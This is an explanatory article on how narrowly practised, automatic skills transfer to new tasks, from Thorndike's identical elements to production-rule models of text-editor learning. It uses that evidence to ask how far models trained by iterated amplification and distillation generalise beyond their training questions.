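# Narrow transfer of automatic expertise, and what it implies for AI models trained by distillation

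## What are transfer, automatic skill and distillation?

In the psychology of learning, transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. A pianist who takes up the organ usually learns faster than a beginner, and the difference is transfer. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since the start of the twentieth century, largely because schools, armies and airlines train people on one thing in the hope that they will do something else better. This often doesn't work, and a skill practised until it is automatic often helps little on tasks that look related.

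A similar question has come up about one proposal for training AI models. A person slowly works out answers with the help of AI assistants, and a fast model is then trained to give the same answers at once. Like a practised person, the fast model does immediately what once took many steps. It is much less clear how far its skill extends beyond the questions it was trained on.

### Transfer and its measure

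*Transfer*, a chapter on training from the US National Academies, calls transfer positive when earlier learning makes a new task easier to learn or perform, and negative when it makes the new task harder. For a French driver in England, most driving skills transfer positively, but the habit of going counterclockwise around roundabouts transfers negatively, because English traffic goes clockwise.

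Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the practised one, and far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with it. *Teaching Transfer* gives a car driver driving a truck as an example of near transfer. Its example of far transfer is Shakespeare's metaphor of summer's lease, which applies knowledge about landlords to the weather. Most real cases fall somewhere between, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance, so two researchers can agree on a result but disagree about whether the transfer was far. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, acknowledges that similarity between tasks can be defined in several ways, and calls transfer far when the specifics of the two tasks differ. According to the theory that Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published in 1901, transfer happens only through the parts that two tasks have in common, their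 identical elements.

To measure transfer, an experimenter needs two groups. The control group practises the new task from the start. The transfer group spends the same amount of time practising some other task and only then turns to the new one. A common measure is percent transfer:

percent transfer = 100 × (C₁ − T₁) ÷ (C₁ − C₂)

C₁ is the control group's time on its first attempt at the new task, C₂ is its time after practicing that task, and T₁ is the transfer group's time on its first attempt at the new task. The top of the fraction is the time saved by practicing the other task, and the bottom is the time saved by the same amount of practice on the new task.

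Suppose office workers who have never used a certain accounting program take 40 minutes to enter a batch of invoices, and 20 minutes after ten hours of practice with it. Other workers practice for ten hours on a rival program, then switch, and take 28 minutes for their first batch. Direct practice saved 20 minutes and practice on the rival program saved 12, so percent transfer is 12/20, or 60 percent. If the workers who switched had taken 44 minutes, percent transfer would have been −20 percent, which is called negative transfer.

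Researchers divide the saving by different quantities. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide written for the US Air Force, mentions that several formulas are in use and chooses one that divides the saving by the control group's whole score. With the invented figures above, that gives 12 ÷ 40, or 30 percent, which is half the earlier number from the same data. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

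Percent transfer also doesn't account for the time spent on the earlier task. In Payne's example, student pilots need 10 hours in an aircraft to reach a set standard, but only 5 if they trained in a simulator first. His formula gives 50 percent transfer whether the simulator training took 5 hours or 50. He therefore describes a second measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the hours saved by the hours spent on the earlier task. The ratio would be 1.0 for 5 simulator hours and 0.1 for 50.

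The first-attempt measure C₁ − T₁ also misses learners who start a new task no better than novices but then improve faster. This may matter less for an AI model than for a trainee, since users mostly want a right answer the first time they ask.

### From facts to procedures

Automatization is the process by which a slow, deliberate procedure becomes fast and needs little attention. The National Academies chapter uses the example of driving a car with a manual gearbox. A beginner silently recites the steps of pressing the clutch with the left foot, lifting the right foot off the gas and moving a hand to the lever. An experienced driver just changes gear, and may not be aware of exactly what her feet are doing.

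The psychologist John Anderson built a theory called ACT around this transition. It distinguishes declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, which holds skills. Many skills begin as facts that the learner can put into words. Practice compiles these facts into production rules, which link a condition to an action. One of the driver's rules might be "if the goal is third gear and the clutch is down, move the lever to third". When that condition is met, she moves the lever without having to recall the instruction. Often several rules match at once, and then the more specific and the stronger ones have the advantage. Each use makes a rule stronger.

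Practice also builds chunks, which are familiar patterns that a person stores in memory and recognises as one unit. A fluent reader recognises the word "clutch" as a whole, while a child learning to read sees six separate letters.

According to Taatgen, the dominant idea in models of skill learning is that people start with general but inefficient problem-solving methods and end with efficient knowledge specific to one task. If so, people get faster with practice partly because what they know becomes less general. Taatgen thinks the usual models make learned knowledge too specific. Experiments have found that some learned skills help with others, which would be impossible if everything a person learned were specific to its task.

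Gordon Logan proposed a rival account in 1988, in which practice leaves a person with a separate memory of every solved case. When the person faces a problem, they start on the slow method while also searching memory for the answer, and use whichever result comes first. After enough repetitions, memory is nearly always faster. A driver using compiled rules and a driver recalling past cases might look equally fluent, but they would differ on a case neither has met. The first could apply any rule whose condition holds, while the second would have no stored answer and would have to use the slow method.

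### Amplification and distillation

Developers commonly train a model on examples that people have produced, or on people's judgments of what the model did. Neither works when the task is too hard for a person to do or to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Human judgments of such designs may be far from the best available, and a developer who preferred to train on real outcomes would wait ten years for each new data point. Their proposal, iterated amplification, is to let a person answer with help from copies of the very model in training. The loop runs as follows:

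1. A person takes a hard question and breaks off a smaller one, such as which design costs less to maintain. A copy of the current model, A, answers it. The person reads the answer, puts another subquestion to another copy, and after several rounds answers the original question.
2. The developers save the question with its final answer, and collect many such pairs.
3. They train a model to go straight from the question to the final answer.
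4. The newly trained model replaces A. The person now has better assistants, can answer harder questions with them, and the cycle starts again.

The person and the copies together are the amplified overseer. Step 3 is distillation, which generally means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower or larger system. The result is called a distilled model. In their implementation, Christiano and colleagues run the steps in parallel and keep updating a single model, but the logic is the same.

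At first the model, A, answers at random. The person can answer some easy questions alone, and A learns to copy those answers. The person can then use A's answers to easy questions to work out slightly harder ones. A learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. Each round requires only that a person with several copies of A does somewhat better than one copy alone, and a ten percent improvement is enough for A to learn from.

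AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, is a familiar example of such a loop. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess. A search then uses these outputs to guide 1,600 simulations from the position, and it usually finds much stronger moves than the first guess (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Training moves the guess towards the search result by minimising a loss that includes −Σ π log p, summed over moves, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The updated network then guides the search, which makes the whole program stronger, and "the process begins again", as Silver and Hassabis (2017) put it in *AlphaGo Zero*. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of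 3,055 when it played its first guess without search, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning three games in four, so the network had learned much of what the search adds but was still far weaker without it. Christiano (2017) compares this loop to amplification in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where the search plays the role of the amplified overseer and the network is the model that learns to bypass it. One difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas for a question about transit policy the only standard is how the person splits the question and combines the answers.

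Christiano and colleagues tested their loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's place. In one problem, a shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position by a fixed rule, and the model has to say where a given item ends up after k shuffles. To answer for 12 shuffles, the algorithm asks a copy of the model where the item is after 6, then asks where an item starting from there would be after 6 more. The model sees only the original question and the final position, so it has to learn to answer in a single step. It learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. Each problem took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable and require little expert effort, but the experiments did not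 test whether people can split up real questions in a useful way, as Christiano and colleagues say themselves.

In these experiments, the distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified overseer it was imitating, even on the kinds of question it had practised. The model also doesn't learn the method of splitting questions. Its training pairs contain only the question and the final answer, without the subquestions in between, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers by some procedure of its own, possibly one that treats the problem as a whole. The comparison with the driver is weaker here, because she once followed the steps herself and can go back to them if she stalls on a hill.

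The result then depends on which questions went into the training. The training distribution is the range of tasks from which a learner's practice was drawn, along with their frequencies. A task is out-of-distribution if its kind was absent or almost absent from that range. Christiano and colleagues write that the loop works only if the distribution covers both the questions the developers care about and every subquestion that comes up along the way. In the shuffle problem, they arranged this by hand. The harder answers depend on the easiest questions, those about 2 or 3 shuffles, but an even draw from 2 to 63 shuffles would have produced these only about 3 percent of the time. Drawing by size class instead raised their share to a fifth of the practice. For a transit system, nobody can write out all the subquestions beforehand, and Christiano and colleagues leave the choice of distribution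 to whoever designs the system.

The distilled model has practised on questions that the amplified overseer handled, but people will eventually ask it others. It may answer those well too, or its skill may stop near the edge of its practice, as a narrow reading of the human evidence would suggest. In principle, researchers could test this with the same two-group experiment used on people. They could train one model on the old questions and another on the new ones, with the same number of examples, and then compare the models' errors on the new questions, where psychologists compare minutes. In practice, the second model needs correct answers to the new questions, and for the hardest ones the only source may be the amplified overseer, which would need the full effort per question that distillation is supposed to save.

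## Does practice strengthen a general faculty or only particular habits?

Many nineteenth-century educators believed in the doctrine of formal discipline, which held that the mind has a few general faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and that hard study strengthens them as exercise strengthens a muscle. They favoured Latin and geometry. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, explains that both subjects seemed to demand logical thinking, so educators expected pupils who studied them to reason logically about other things too. On this view, the subjects were worth studying even if few pupils would use them after leaving school.

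If observation is a single faculty, then a person who gets better at observing one kind of thing should get better at observing every kind by a similar amount. An experiment can test this. William James tried something similar on his own memory, and reported in 1890 that memorising *Paradise Lost* did not help him memorise French poetry.

### Judging areas by eye

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested how well people judge size, a skill that carpenters and tobacco buyers pick up at work. People first estimated the areas of rectangles, triangles, circles and trapezoids, with samples of 10, 25 and 100 sq. cm to guide them. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 sq. cm, roughly from a large postage stamp to a drinks coaster, and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they returned to the test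 shapes, many of which were larger than any of the practice rectangles.

The tests gave no feedback, so if people did worse on triangles than at the end of their training, the cause might be the missing feedback and not the shape. The two psychologists had found that skill at judging rectangles with feedback was largely separate from skill at judging the same rectangles without it. They therefore measured how much people improved at judging the familiar rectangles without feedback, and compared results on the other shapes with that improvement.

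People improved more on the practised rectangles than on the other shapes. Among the four people who took the full set of tests, the improvement generally shrank as the test shapes got bigger, whether or not the shape also changed. Areas of 240 sq. cm and over were an exception, and Thorndike and Woodworth did not think this was due to chance.

The effects of training also varied greatly between people. Two subjects listed as W. and T., presumably Woodworth and Thorndike, trained on rectangles measured in square inches, and each cut his average error from about 0.5 to 0.2 square inches. On triangles, T.'s average error fell from 0.68 to 0.30, while W.'s rose from 0.11 to 0.26. W. had started unusually well, so part of his decline may be due to chance. But he also became worse at judging lines of 6 to 12 inches after practising on lines of up to an inch and a half. Thorndike and Woodworth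 argued that if training strengthened a faculty of discrimination, everyone should have benefited fairly evenly, since they all followed the same plan.

One of the largest gains took almost no practice. A woman listed as N., who had little idea how big a square centimetre was, misjudged the areas of four small shapes by 22.7 sq. cm on average. She then spent two minutes looking at sample areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 sq. cm, and her average error dropped to 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of training on rectangles brought it down only to 6.0. Four shapes is a very small sample, but most of her improvement on new shapes seems to have come from learning how big the unit was, which she could have applied to any shape.

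In the last of their three papers, Thorndike and Woodworth studied attention. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this training, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital *A*s scattered among other capitals. Their speed on these tests improved more readily than their accuracy, but eight people who took three of the tests twice without any training also needed 5 to 14 percent less time the second time. In a separate trial, W. spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. By the end he took 30 percent less time and made half as many errors. When he marked other parts of speech, his time barely changed and his errors rose from 15 to 50.

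The oddest result was that accuracy on the training rectangles sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring sizes. One person's root-mean-square error was 6.2 sq. cm for rectangles of 41 sq. cm and 3.1 sq. cm for rectangles of 42. A general ability to judge area should give nearly equal accuracy at two sizes that hardly anyone could tell apart. But each figure rests on only ten guesses, and among 90 pairs of neighbouring sizes a few big jumps will occur by chance. The two psychologists therefore counted the big jumps in each record and calculated the odds against their being due to chance. The odds were only 7 to 1 for this person, but in four of the six records they could practically rule chance out.

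Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that even judging areas of 40 to 50 sq. cm is a bundle of separate abilities. A more mundane explanation may be that people learned to recognise certain rectangles by their proportions. Thorndike and Woodworth suspected cues of this sort in a similar set of shapes. The skill would then look more like Logan's store of solved cases than a sense of area, but under either explanation the accuracy was specific to particular items.

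### The theory of identical elements

The mind, in their words, is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". Attention and accuracy are then just names for large collections of separate habits, which is why transfer would need identical elements. Thorndike stated the theory more exactly in 1903. A change in one mental function alters another "only in so far as the two functions have as factors identical elements", and the size of the effect is whatever the change in those common elements produces. As a rough formula:

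gain on task B from practising task A = sum of the gains in each element that A and B share

Practice at addition improves multiplication, for example, because multiplying includes adding. If two tasks share nothing, the sum is zero.

The two psychologists also found that small changes in the material reduced the gain from practice, and that larger changes generally reduced it more. They inferred that the gain always disappears completely at some point, and that this point is nearer to the practised task than people had supposed. The area tests are fair evidence for the general decline, but the point of complete loss is an extrapolation, and the exception at 240 sq. cm is a reason to doubt that the decline is always steady.

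By later standards the evidence is thin. Only six people took any of the tests in the main area experiments, and many of the other results come from two or three subjects. Those main experiments included no training on triangles or the other new shapes, so percent transfer, as defined earlier, can't be calculated from them. The area tests also had no untrained group, but this matters less because any benefit from taking a test twice would have made transfer look larger, and little transfer appeared. Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments "rough" and claimed to show only general tendencies.

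Thorndike later got similar results from a much larger study of schools. He compared high school pupils' scores on standardised tests in autumn and spring, according to the courses they had taken in between. AFT summarises the result for Latin as no better performance by the pupils who took it. Averaged over two rounds of testing, the second with about 5,000 pupils, his estimates were +3.0 points for algebra, geometry and trigonometry, +0.8 for Latin and French, and +0.8 for physical training. Pupils who began with high scores gained most whatever they studied. Thorndike thought this explained Latin's reputation, since good thinkers had been the ones who took it. People have since revived the hope behind formal discipline, first for computer programming and more recently for brain training.

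A more serious problem is that nobody had defined an element in a way researchers could test. Thorndike's examples ranged from eye movements to ideas about method, and he formally defined identical elements as mental processes with the same cell action in the brain, which no one could observe. If a researcher sees transfer first and then decides what the shared elements must have been, the reasoning is circular, as the National Academies chapter points out, and no result could count against the theory.

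The 1901 papers contain reasoning of both kinds. When speed carried over from one word-marking task to another, Thorndike and Woodworth suggested that both tasks used the same habits of eye movement, but they had not recorded anyone's eye movements. With letters, accuracy improved most for the pairs *s* and *p*, and *e* and *r*. This is a better case because each pair shares a letter with the practised pair, so the result could have been predicted beforehand.

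Choosing the elements in advance is hard because the ones that matter may not be visible. The National Academies chapter describes a 1982 experiment by Donald MacKay in which speakers of English and German repeated one sentence 12 times, as fast as they could. They got steadily faster, and when they switched to the other language, they said the translation as fast as the last repetition. Someone who looked only at mouth movements would have predicted little transfer. MacKay proposed that the speakers had been practising the meaning, which was new to them, while the sounds of both languages were already too well practised to improve. This explanation avoids circularity because it also predicts where transfer should be weak. Someone who practises writing with one hand should gain much less with the other, since the other hand's movements are unpractised. Later psychologists proposed production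 rules as the elements, which a researcher can list before the experiment starts.

In *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity*, Lintern, Kugler and Motavalli (2024) say that what counts as an identical element is still largely unspecified. They also object that Thorndike's theory implies no exercise could prepare people for a task better than the same amount of practice on the task itself, but some changes that make training less like the task have improved transfer. In their view, only functional similarities matter. A student pilot has to learn how the aircraft responds to the controls, and the colour of the fuselage makes no difference.

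This is a good objection to counting shared features, but a weaker one to the 1903 rule, which depends on how much practice changes the shared elements. An hour on an exercise that isolates the hardest part of landing may improve that part more than an hour of complete landings would.

### Judd's underwater targets

Charles Judd, a psychologist in Chicago, thought people carry over general principles to new tasks if they have understood them. In 1908 he described an experiment in which boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. One group had heard an explanation of refraction and the other had only practised. At first the two groups did about equally well. Then the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches. The boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while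 the others kept making large errors because the correction they had learned was wrong for the new depth.

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) presents Judd's experiment as a famous case of learning with understanding. But Judd did not report how many boys took part, what they scored or how the experimenters worded the explanation.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 boys of about fourteen. The boys used an air gun because darts bounced off the water. They shot at a target under 6 inches of water, then under 2. One group got no explanation, another read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account with one more sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. The table gives the average number of shots each group needed to master each depth.

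| Group (30 boys each) | At 6 inches | At 2 inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Refraction explained | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Refraction and effect of depth explained | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

The boys with the fullest explanation were about 1.4 shots ahead of the uninstructed boys at both depths. So the principle probably helped, although even the clearest of these differences, at 2 inches, is only a little over two standard errors. But it helped as much on the first problem as on the second, whereas Judd had seen an advantage only after the change of depth. The National Research Council therefore seems too generous in calling this a conceptual replication. The study also can't show how much transfer there was in any group, because no boys started at 2 inches. The target appears only about an inch from its true place at that depth, compared with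 three inches at the first, so some or all of the improvement may have come from an easier problem.

Thorndike could answer Judd because he counted general principles among the elements that tasks can share. A boy who uses the idea of refraction at both depths is using an identical element. Counting principles as elements keeps the theory intact but makes it much less restrictive. If any idea that helps in two tasks is an element, Thorndike and Judd disagree only about how often principles transfer.

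### Learning the next task faster

In the 1901 experiments, the two psychologists measured how well people did on the new shapes in a single test, not how fast they would have improved with practice. Like any measure of first attempts, their tests would not have detected the benefit to people whom the training had only made faster learners.

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz distinguish two ways to test transfer. They call the usual test "sequestered problem solving" because it cuts people off, like a jury, from books, colleagues, feedback and second tries. They would also test preparation for future learning, meaning how well people learn something new when they have such help. They blame sequestered tests for much of the pessimism about transfer, such as the psychologist Douglas Detterman's 1993 verdict that it is rare and depends on how similar the two situations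 are.

In one study, fifth graders and college students drew up plans to save the bald eagle from extinction. Neither group's plans were close to adequate, so the college students' extra years of education had not transferred on this sequestered test, in which students could not consult other sources. When asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. The college students' questions were better, but the researchers did not measure whether those students then learned more about eagles. The groups also differed in age and much else besides schooling.

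A study of how to teach theories of memory is more convincing, because it measured the effect of later teaching. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter that described the same experiments and explained the results. Both groups then heard the same lecture, while a third group studied the data a second time instead. All three groups then predicted the results of a new experiment. Among the students who heard the lecture, those who had studied the data did much better than those who had summarised the chapter. The third group did very poorly, so a test given before the lecture would probably have missed the value of studying the data. However, the data and the lecture both concerned memory experiments, so the result is consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory.

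## Can the amount of transfer be predicted from shared rules?

In the 1980s, Kevin Singley and John Anderson, the psychologist who developed ACT, treated identical elements as production rules, the if-then units of skill. Because these rules can be counted, researchers can use the number that two tasks share to predict the amount of transfer between them, then test that prediction by experiment.

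The test used three text editors, ED, EDT and Emacs, which were suitable because they do the same job with different commands. ED and EDT are line editors, an old type that shows one line at a time and makes the user type a command for every change. In ED, for example, "s/is/was/p" replaces "is" with "was" in the current line. Emacs is a screen editor, which shows a page of text and lets the user move a cursor around it.

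### Writing the rules down

Suppose a typist has a printed page with corrections marked on it and has to make the same corrections in a computer file. Rules like these would cover part of her work:

- If the goal is to make the next correction and none is in mind, then look for the next mark on the printed page.
- If the goal is to reach the marked line in Emacs and the cursor is on an earlier line, then press control-n.
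- If the goal is to delete the marked line in Emacs and the cursor is on it, then press control-k.

The first rule doesn't depend on the editor, so a typist who learned it with ED can use it again with Emacs. The other two don't help in ED, where the command for deleting a line is a full stop followed by *d*. Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three programs, according to the National Academies chapter. Some rules applied to all three editors, others to two or only one. The shared rules mostly concerned planning, while the rules for particular keystrokes differed.

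### Six days with three editors

Taatgen describes the experiment, which Singley and Anderson published in 1985. The learners were students at a secretarial school who typed well but had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day for six days, and each day began with instructions for that day's editor, limited to the commands they would need. They then worked through printed 18-line pages, each marked with six corrections. A correction could be an insertion, deletion or replacement of anything from one character to a whole line.

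Five groups used the editors in different orders, and a sixth served as a typing control.

| Days 1 and 2 | Days 3 and 4 | Days 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs | Emacs | Emacs |
| ED | ED | Emacs |
| EDT | EDT | Emacs |
| ED | EDT | Emacs |
| EDT | ED | Emacs |

On day 3, two groups switched from one line editor to the other, and two others kept using the same one. On day 5, everyone who had used line editors used Emacs for the first time, so Singley and Anderson could compare them with the group that had used Emacs all along.

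The learners' practice with one line editor carried over almost completely to the other. People who started with ED needed 115 seconds per correction on their first day. On day 3, people who switched to ED after two days of EDT needed 46 seconds, and those who had used ED from the start needed 44. Two days with EDT had therefore reduced the time by 69 seconds, compared with 71 for two days with ED itself, which is 97 percent transfer on the measure defined earlier. By day 4 the remaining difference had disappeared.

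These times are averages over a whole day's work, though. Someone who had just switched had three hours to learn the new commands, so the first few minutes alone might have shown a larger loss.

Singley and Anderson also used the keystroke record to time the parts of each correction. They divided a correction into getting to the right line and changing it, and each of these into planning and execution. They counted the time from the first keystroke to the last as execution, leaving out any pause of more than two seconds, and counted the rest as planning. Most of the improvement was in planning, as one would expect of people who could already type, so Singley and Anderson tested their predictions on the planning times.

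### Turning the count into a percentage

The prediction is the share of the work in the new editor that familiar rules can do. Rules that fire often count for more:

predicted transfer from A to B = 100 × (uses of the rules that A and B share) ÷ (uses of all the rules that B requires)

In an invented example, a typist has to delete ten lines in an unfamiliar editor. She needs four rules: find the next mark on the page (used 10 times), note which line it refers to (10), move the cursor down one line (20) and press the delete key (10). She knows only the first two from her old editor. These are half of the rules but account for only 20 of the 50 uses, so predicted transfer is 40 percent. If beginners take 100 seconds per deletion and practised users take 50, she should save 40 percent of the difference and start at 80 seconds.

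This calculation assumes that each use of a rule is worth about the same, that a shared rule carries over completely, and that a rule that differs in any way doesn't carry over at all. The last assumption caused problems.

The table compares the predictions with what the learners did, using the figures that Taatgen reports.

| Planning stage | Switch | Observed transfer (%) | Predicted from shared rules (%) |
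|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the line | ED to EDT | 87 | 68 |
| Getting to the line | EDT to ED | 91 | 75 |
| Getting to the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61 | 39 |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105 | 90 |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99 | 85 |
| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62 | 27 |

The 105 percent figure means that people who switched to EDT did slightly better than people who had used it throughout, but the difference is probably noise.

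The predictions put the cases in nearly the right order. As predicted, transfer was higher between line editors than to Emacs, and between line editors it was higher for changing a line than for getting to it. Only the two Emacs figures, which differ by one point, are in the wrong order. But all six predictions are too low, by 14 to 19 points for the line editors. For the move to Emacs, predicted transfer averages 33 percent and observed transfer about 62, so the shared rules account for only about half of the observed transfer.

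The National Academies chapter calls these data strong support for the theory, while Taatgen writes that the model "was clearly missing something". Which verdict is fairer depends on what the theory is used for. The count of shared rules ranks the editors correctly, which is enough for an office manager who wants to know which new editor her staff will find easier. Thorndike made the stronger claim that transfer occurs only through shared elements. If those elements are production rules, nearly half of the transfer to Emacs is unexplained.

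Analysts also have some freedom in how they write the rules. The three commands for deleting a line could be written as three separate rules, or as a single rule, "type this editor's delete command", with the command stored as a fact. The second version would raise the predicted transfer, but Taatgen notes that it isn't entirely clear whether the original theory would count such rules as identical. This is a milder form of the circularity in Thorndike's theory, since analysts still have to make such choices but can make them before seeing the results.

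### A test with a control panel

David Kieras and Susan Bovair developed a similar theory at about the same time and tested it on a different kind of task. In their experiment, described in *The Acquisition of Procedures From Text* (1984), people learned ten procedures for operating a simple control panel to make an indicator light flash. A typical procedure was to turn on a switch, set a selector to a given position, press and release a button, check the light, and put everything back. In some procedures an imaginary component had failed, and the operator had to try another route or report that there was none. Nobody told the learners how the device worked inside, so they had to learn the steps by rote.

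Each sentence of the instructions corresponded to one production rule. A computer program compared each rule in a new procedure with the rules the person had already learned. It classed the rule as identical if the person had met it before, generalizable if it differed from a known rule in a single term, such as the position of the selector, and new otherwise. Kieras and Bovair assumed that only new rules would take much effort to learn.

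Kieras and Bovair tested this by varying the order in which people learned the procedures. A procedure learned first consists largely of new rules, but the same procedure may contain hardly any if it is learned eighth. They used their program to choose three orders in which the number of new rules varied widely, and gave each order to 20 people. This let them separate the effect of new rules from the difficulty of the procedure itself. Each person read the instructions and tried the procedure from memory, went back to the instructions after any error, and moved on after three correct runs in a row.

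The number of new rules accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the 600 training times. It predicted the time for a procedure better than the person's own average did, so the order of training mattered more than whether someone was a fast or slow learner. In the full regression, each new rule added about 19 seconds and each familiar one 11 or 12. Familiar rules still took time, presumably partly because people had to read and carry out every step.

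One group took far longer on its first procedure than the number of new rules would suggest. That procedure was unusually complex, and Kieras (1985) calls the delay an "overload" effect in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*. Predicting time from a simple count assumes that ten new rules take ten times as long as one, which may not be true for a beginner who meets them all at once.

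The reading times are harder to fit into Anderson's theory. On first reading, people spent much longer on sentences that described new rules than on the others, and they recognised a generalizable rule about as quickly as an identical one. They had not yet tried the new procedure, so they can't have formed rules by carrying it out. Kieras and Bovair suggest that readers compared each sentence with what they remembered of earlier instructions. In their fuller account, *The acquisition of procedures from text* (1986), they conclude that this kind of transfer resembles reading comprehension more than the effects of practice.

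If they are right, the number of rules predicted the training times well, but learners transferred facts about the procedures rather than compiled skills. Three correct runs also fall far short of automatic performance. The experiment is good evidence that shared steps make a new procedure easier to learn, but it provides only weak evidence about what happens to a skill after thousands of repetitions.

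Later tests of the count used closely related tasks. Kieras reports that he and Peter Polson found similar predictive power when people learned a word processor. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) describes a further success, using Polson and Kieras's model to predict training time on two screen editors that differed only in whether the user named the action or the object first. Editors this similar are an easy case for any theory of shared elements. Tasks that share a subject but few rules are harder cases.

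### Facts can carry over where rules do not

Singley and Anderson's 1989 book, *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, added studies of students learning calculus. Some of the transfer in these studies matched the overlap in production rules, but some could be explained only by the declarative knowledge, or facts, from which the students had built their rules.

ACT allows both routes because the condition of a compiled rule usually includes a particular goal, while the fact behind the rule isn't tied to one. For example, a student who has differentiated hundreds of products may have a rule that applies only when the goal is to differentiate. If she still remembers the formula, d(uv) = u dv + v du, she can rearrange it to integrate by parts, but she will have to think about it. Anderson (1995), in *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages*, describes this as a trade-off in which procedural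 knowledge gives high performance but low transfer, and declarative knowledge gives the reverse.

Anderson's group then looked for both kinds of transfer in programming. Students learned LISP, Prolog or Pascal from a computer tutor and then moved on to another of the three. They wrote code in the second language little or no faster than beginners, and made as many errors. This result is expected from a count of shared rules, because the tutors used completely different rules for each language.

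Among the same students, those who went from Prolog to LISP did read the LISP instructions much faster than beginners, but only in passages about ideas the two languages share, such as variables and lists. Anderson reports the same pattern in both directions in a large course.

Another study looked at people who already knew two programming languages and solved the same problem in each. The second solution took them less time to plan but no less time to write. They tended to keep the method that had suited the first language even where the second called for a different one, and they often kept their variable names. Apparently they remembered their first program and tried to write an equivalent in the second language.

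These results moved Anderson's view some way back towards Thorndike's. He still thought the 1989 theory explained the data, but he now considered programming skill to be tied to the notation in which a person had learned it. The skill may even depend on the direction of practice. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) notes that people who practised working out what LISP code does were much better at that than at writing it.

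Remembered facts might also explain some of the transfer to Emacs that shared rules did not predict. A person who has spent four days with a line editor knows what it means to replace a string, whatever the command. But the theory was supposed to predict the amount of transfer, and nobody had a method for counting facts that would raise the prediction from 33 percent to 62.

### Smaller elements

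Taatgen proposes that the elements are smaller than production rules. A typical rule checks a few conditions, takes a few actions, and contains particular values such as the name of a key. He breaks rules into steps that each do one thing, which he calls primitive information processing elements. Some compare two pieces of information, for instance to see whether a recalled number matches a number on the screen. The others copy a piece of information from one place to another, for instance from the screen into working memory. His model has about 1,700 of these elements, and none refers to any particular content.

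His example is counting from 2 to 5. The model goes through these steps:

1. It copies the first number, 2, from the screen into working memory and says it.
2. It looks in long-term memory for a fact of the type "order" that begins with 2, and finds that 3 follows 2.
3. It compares 3 with the final number. They differ, so it copies 3 into working memory, says it, and looks up the next number.
4. When the number it has just recalled matches the final number, it says that number and stops.

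To answer the question "Is a canary an animal?", the model looks up a "category" fact for "canary" and retrieves "bird". It compares "bird" with "animal" and, because they differ, looks up the category of "bird". This retrieves "animal", which matches, so the model answers yes. The comparisons and copies are mostly the same as in counting, but with "category" instead of "order". Only the ending differs, because a search such as "Is a shark a mammal?" can run out of facts, in which case the answer is no.

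The model is slow at first because it has to recall each step of its instructions separately. With practice, steps that regularly follow one another merge into larger units. The early units work with any content. For example, one might copy an item into working memory, output it and use it to search long-term memory, whether the item is a number or a bird. Only the last merger adds particular values, producing a rule that works only for counting. A model that has learned to count therefore already has the general units for the first step of the category task, and needs one more merger to complete the rule.

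This makes transfer possible between tasks on different subjects. However, the example shows how the mechanism would work in a computer model and is not an experiment with people.

Deleting a line requires the same comparisons and copies in all three editors, with the keystroke filled in as a value. Someone who has mastered this in ED therefore has only the last merger left to make in Emacs. Moving to the right line differs more between the editors. A line editor doesn't show the surrounding text, so in Taatgen's model the user tracks the current line with a procedure much like counting, while an Emacs user can look at the screen. As a result, the two line editors share the whole rule for moving down, and Emacs shares one comparison and one copy with them.

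The model predicts 66 and 57 percent transfer to Emacs for the two planning stages, where people showed 61 and 62 percent. Across all six comparisons, its predictions are off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for predictions based on shared rules. Because it simulates learning, it also predicts the time per correction on each day. Taatgen reports that the model also fits Elio's 1986 study better than whole rules do. In that study, people memorised a series of calculations and then had to change part of it.

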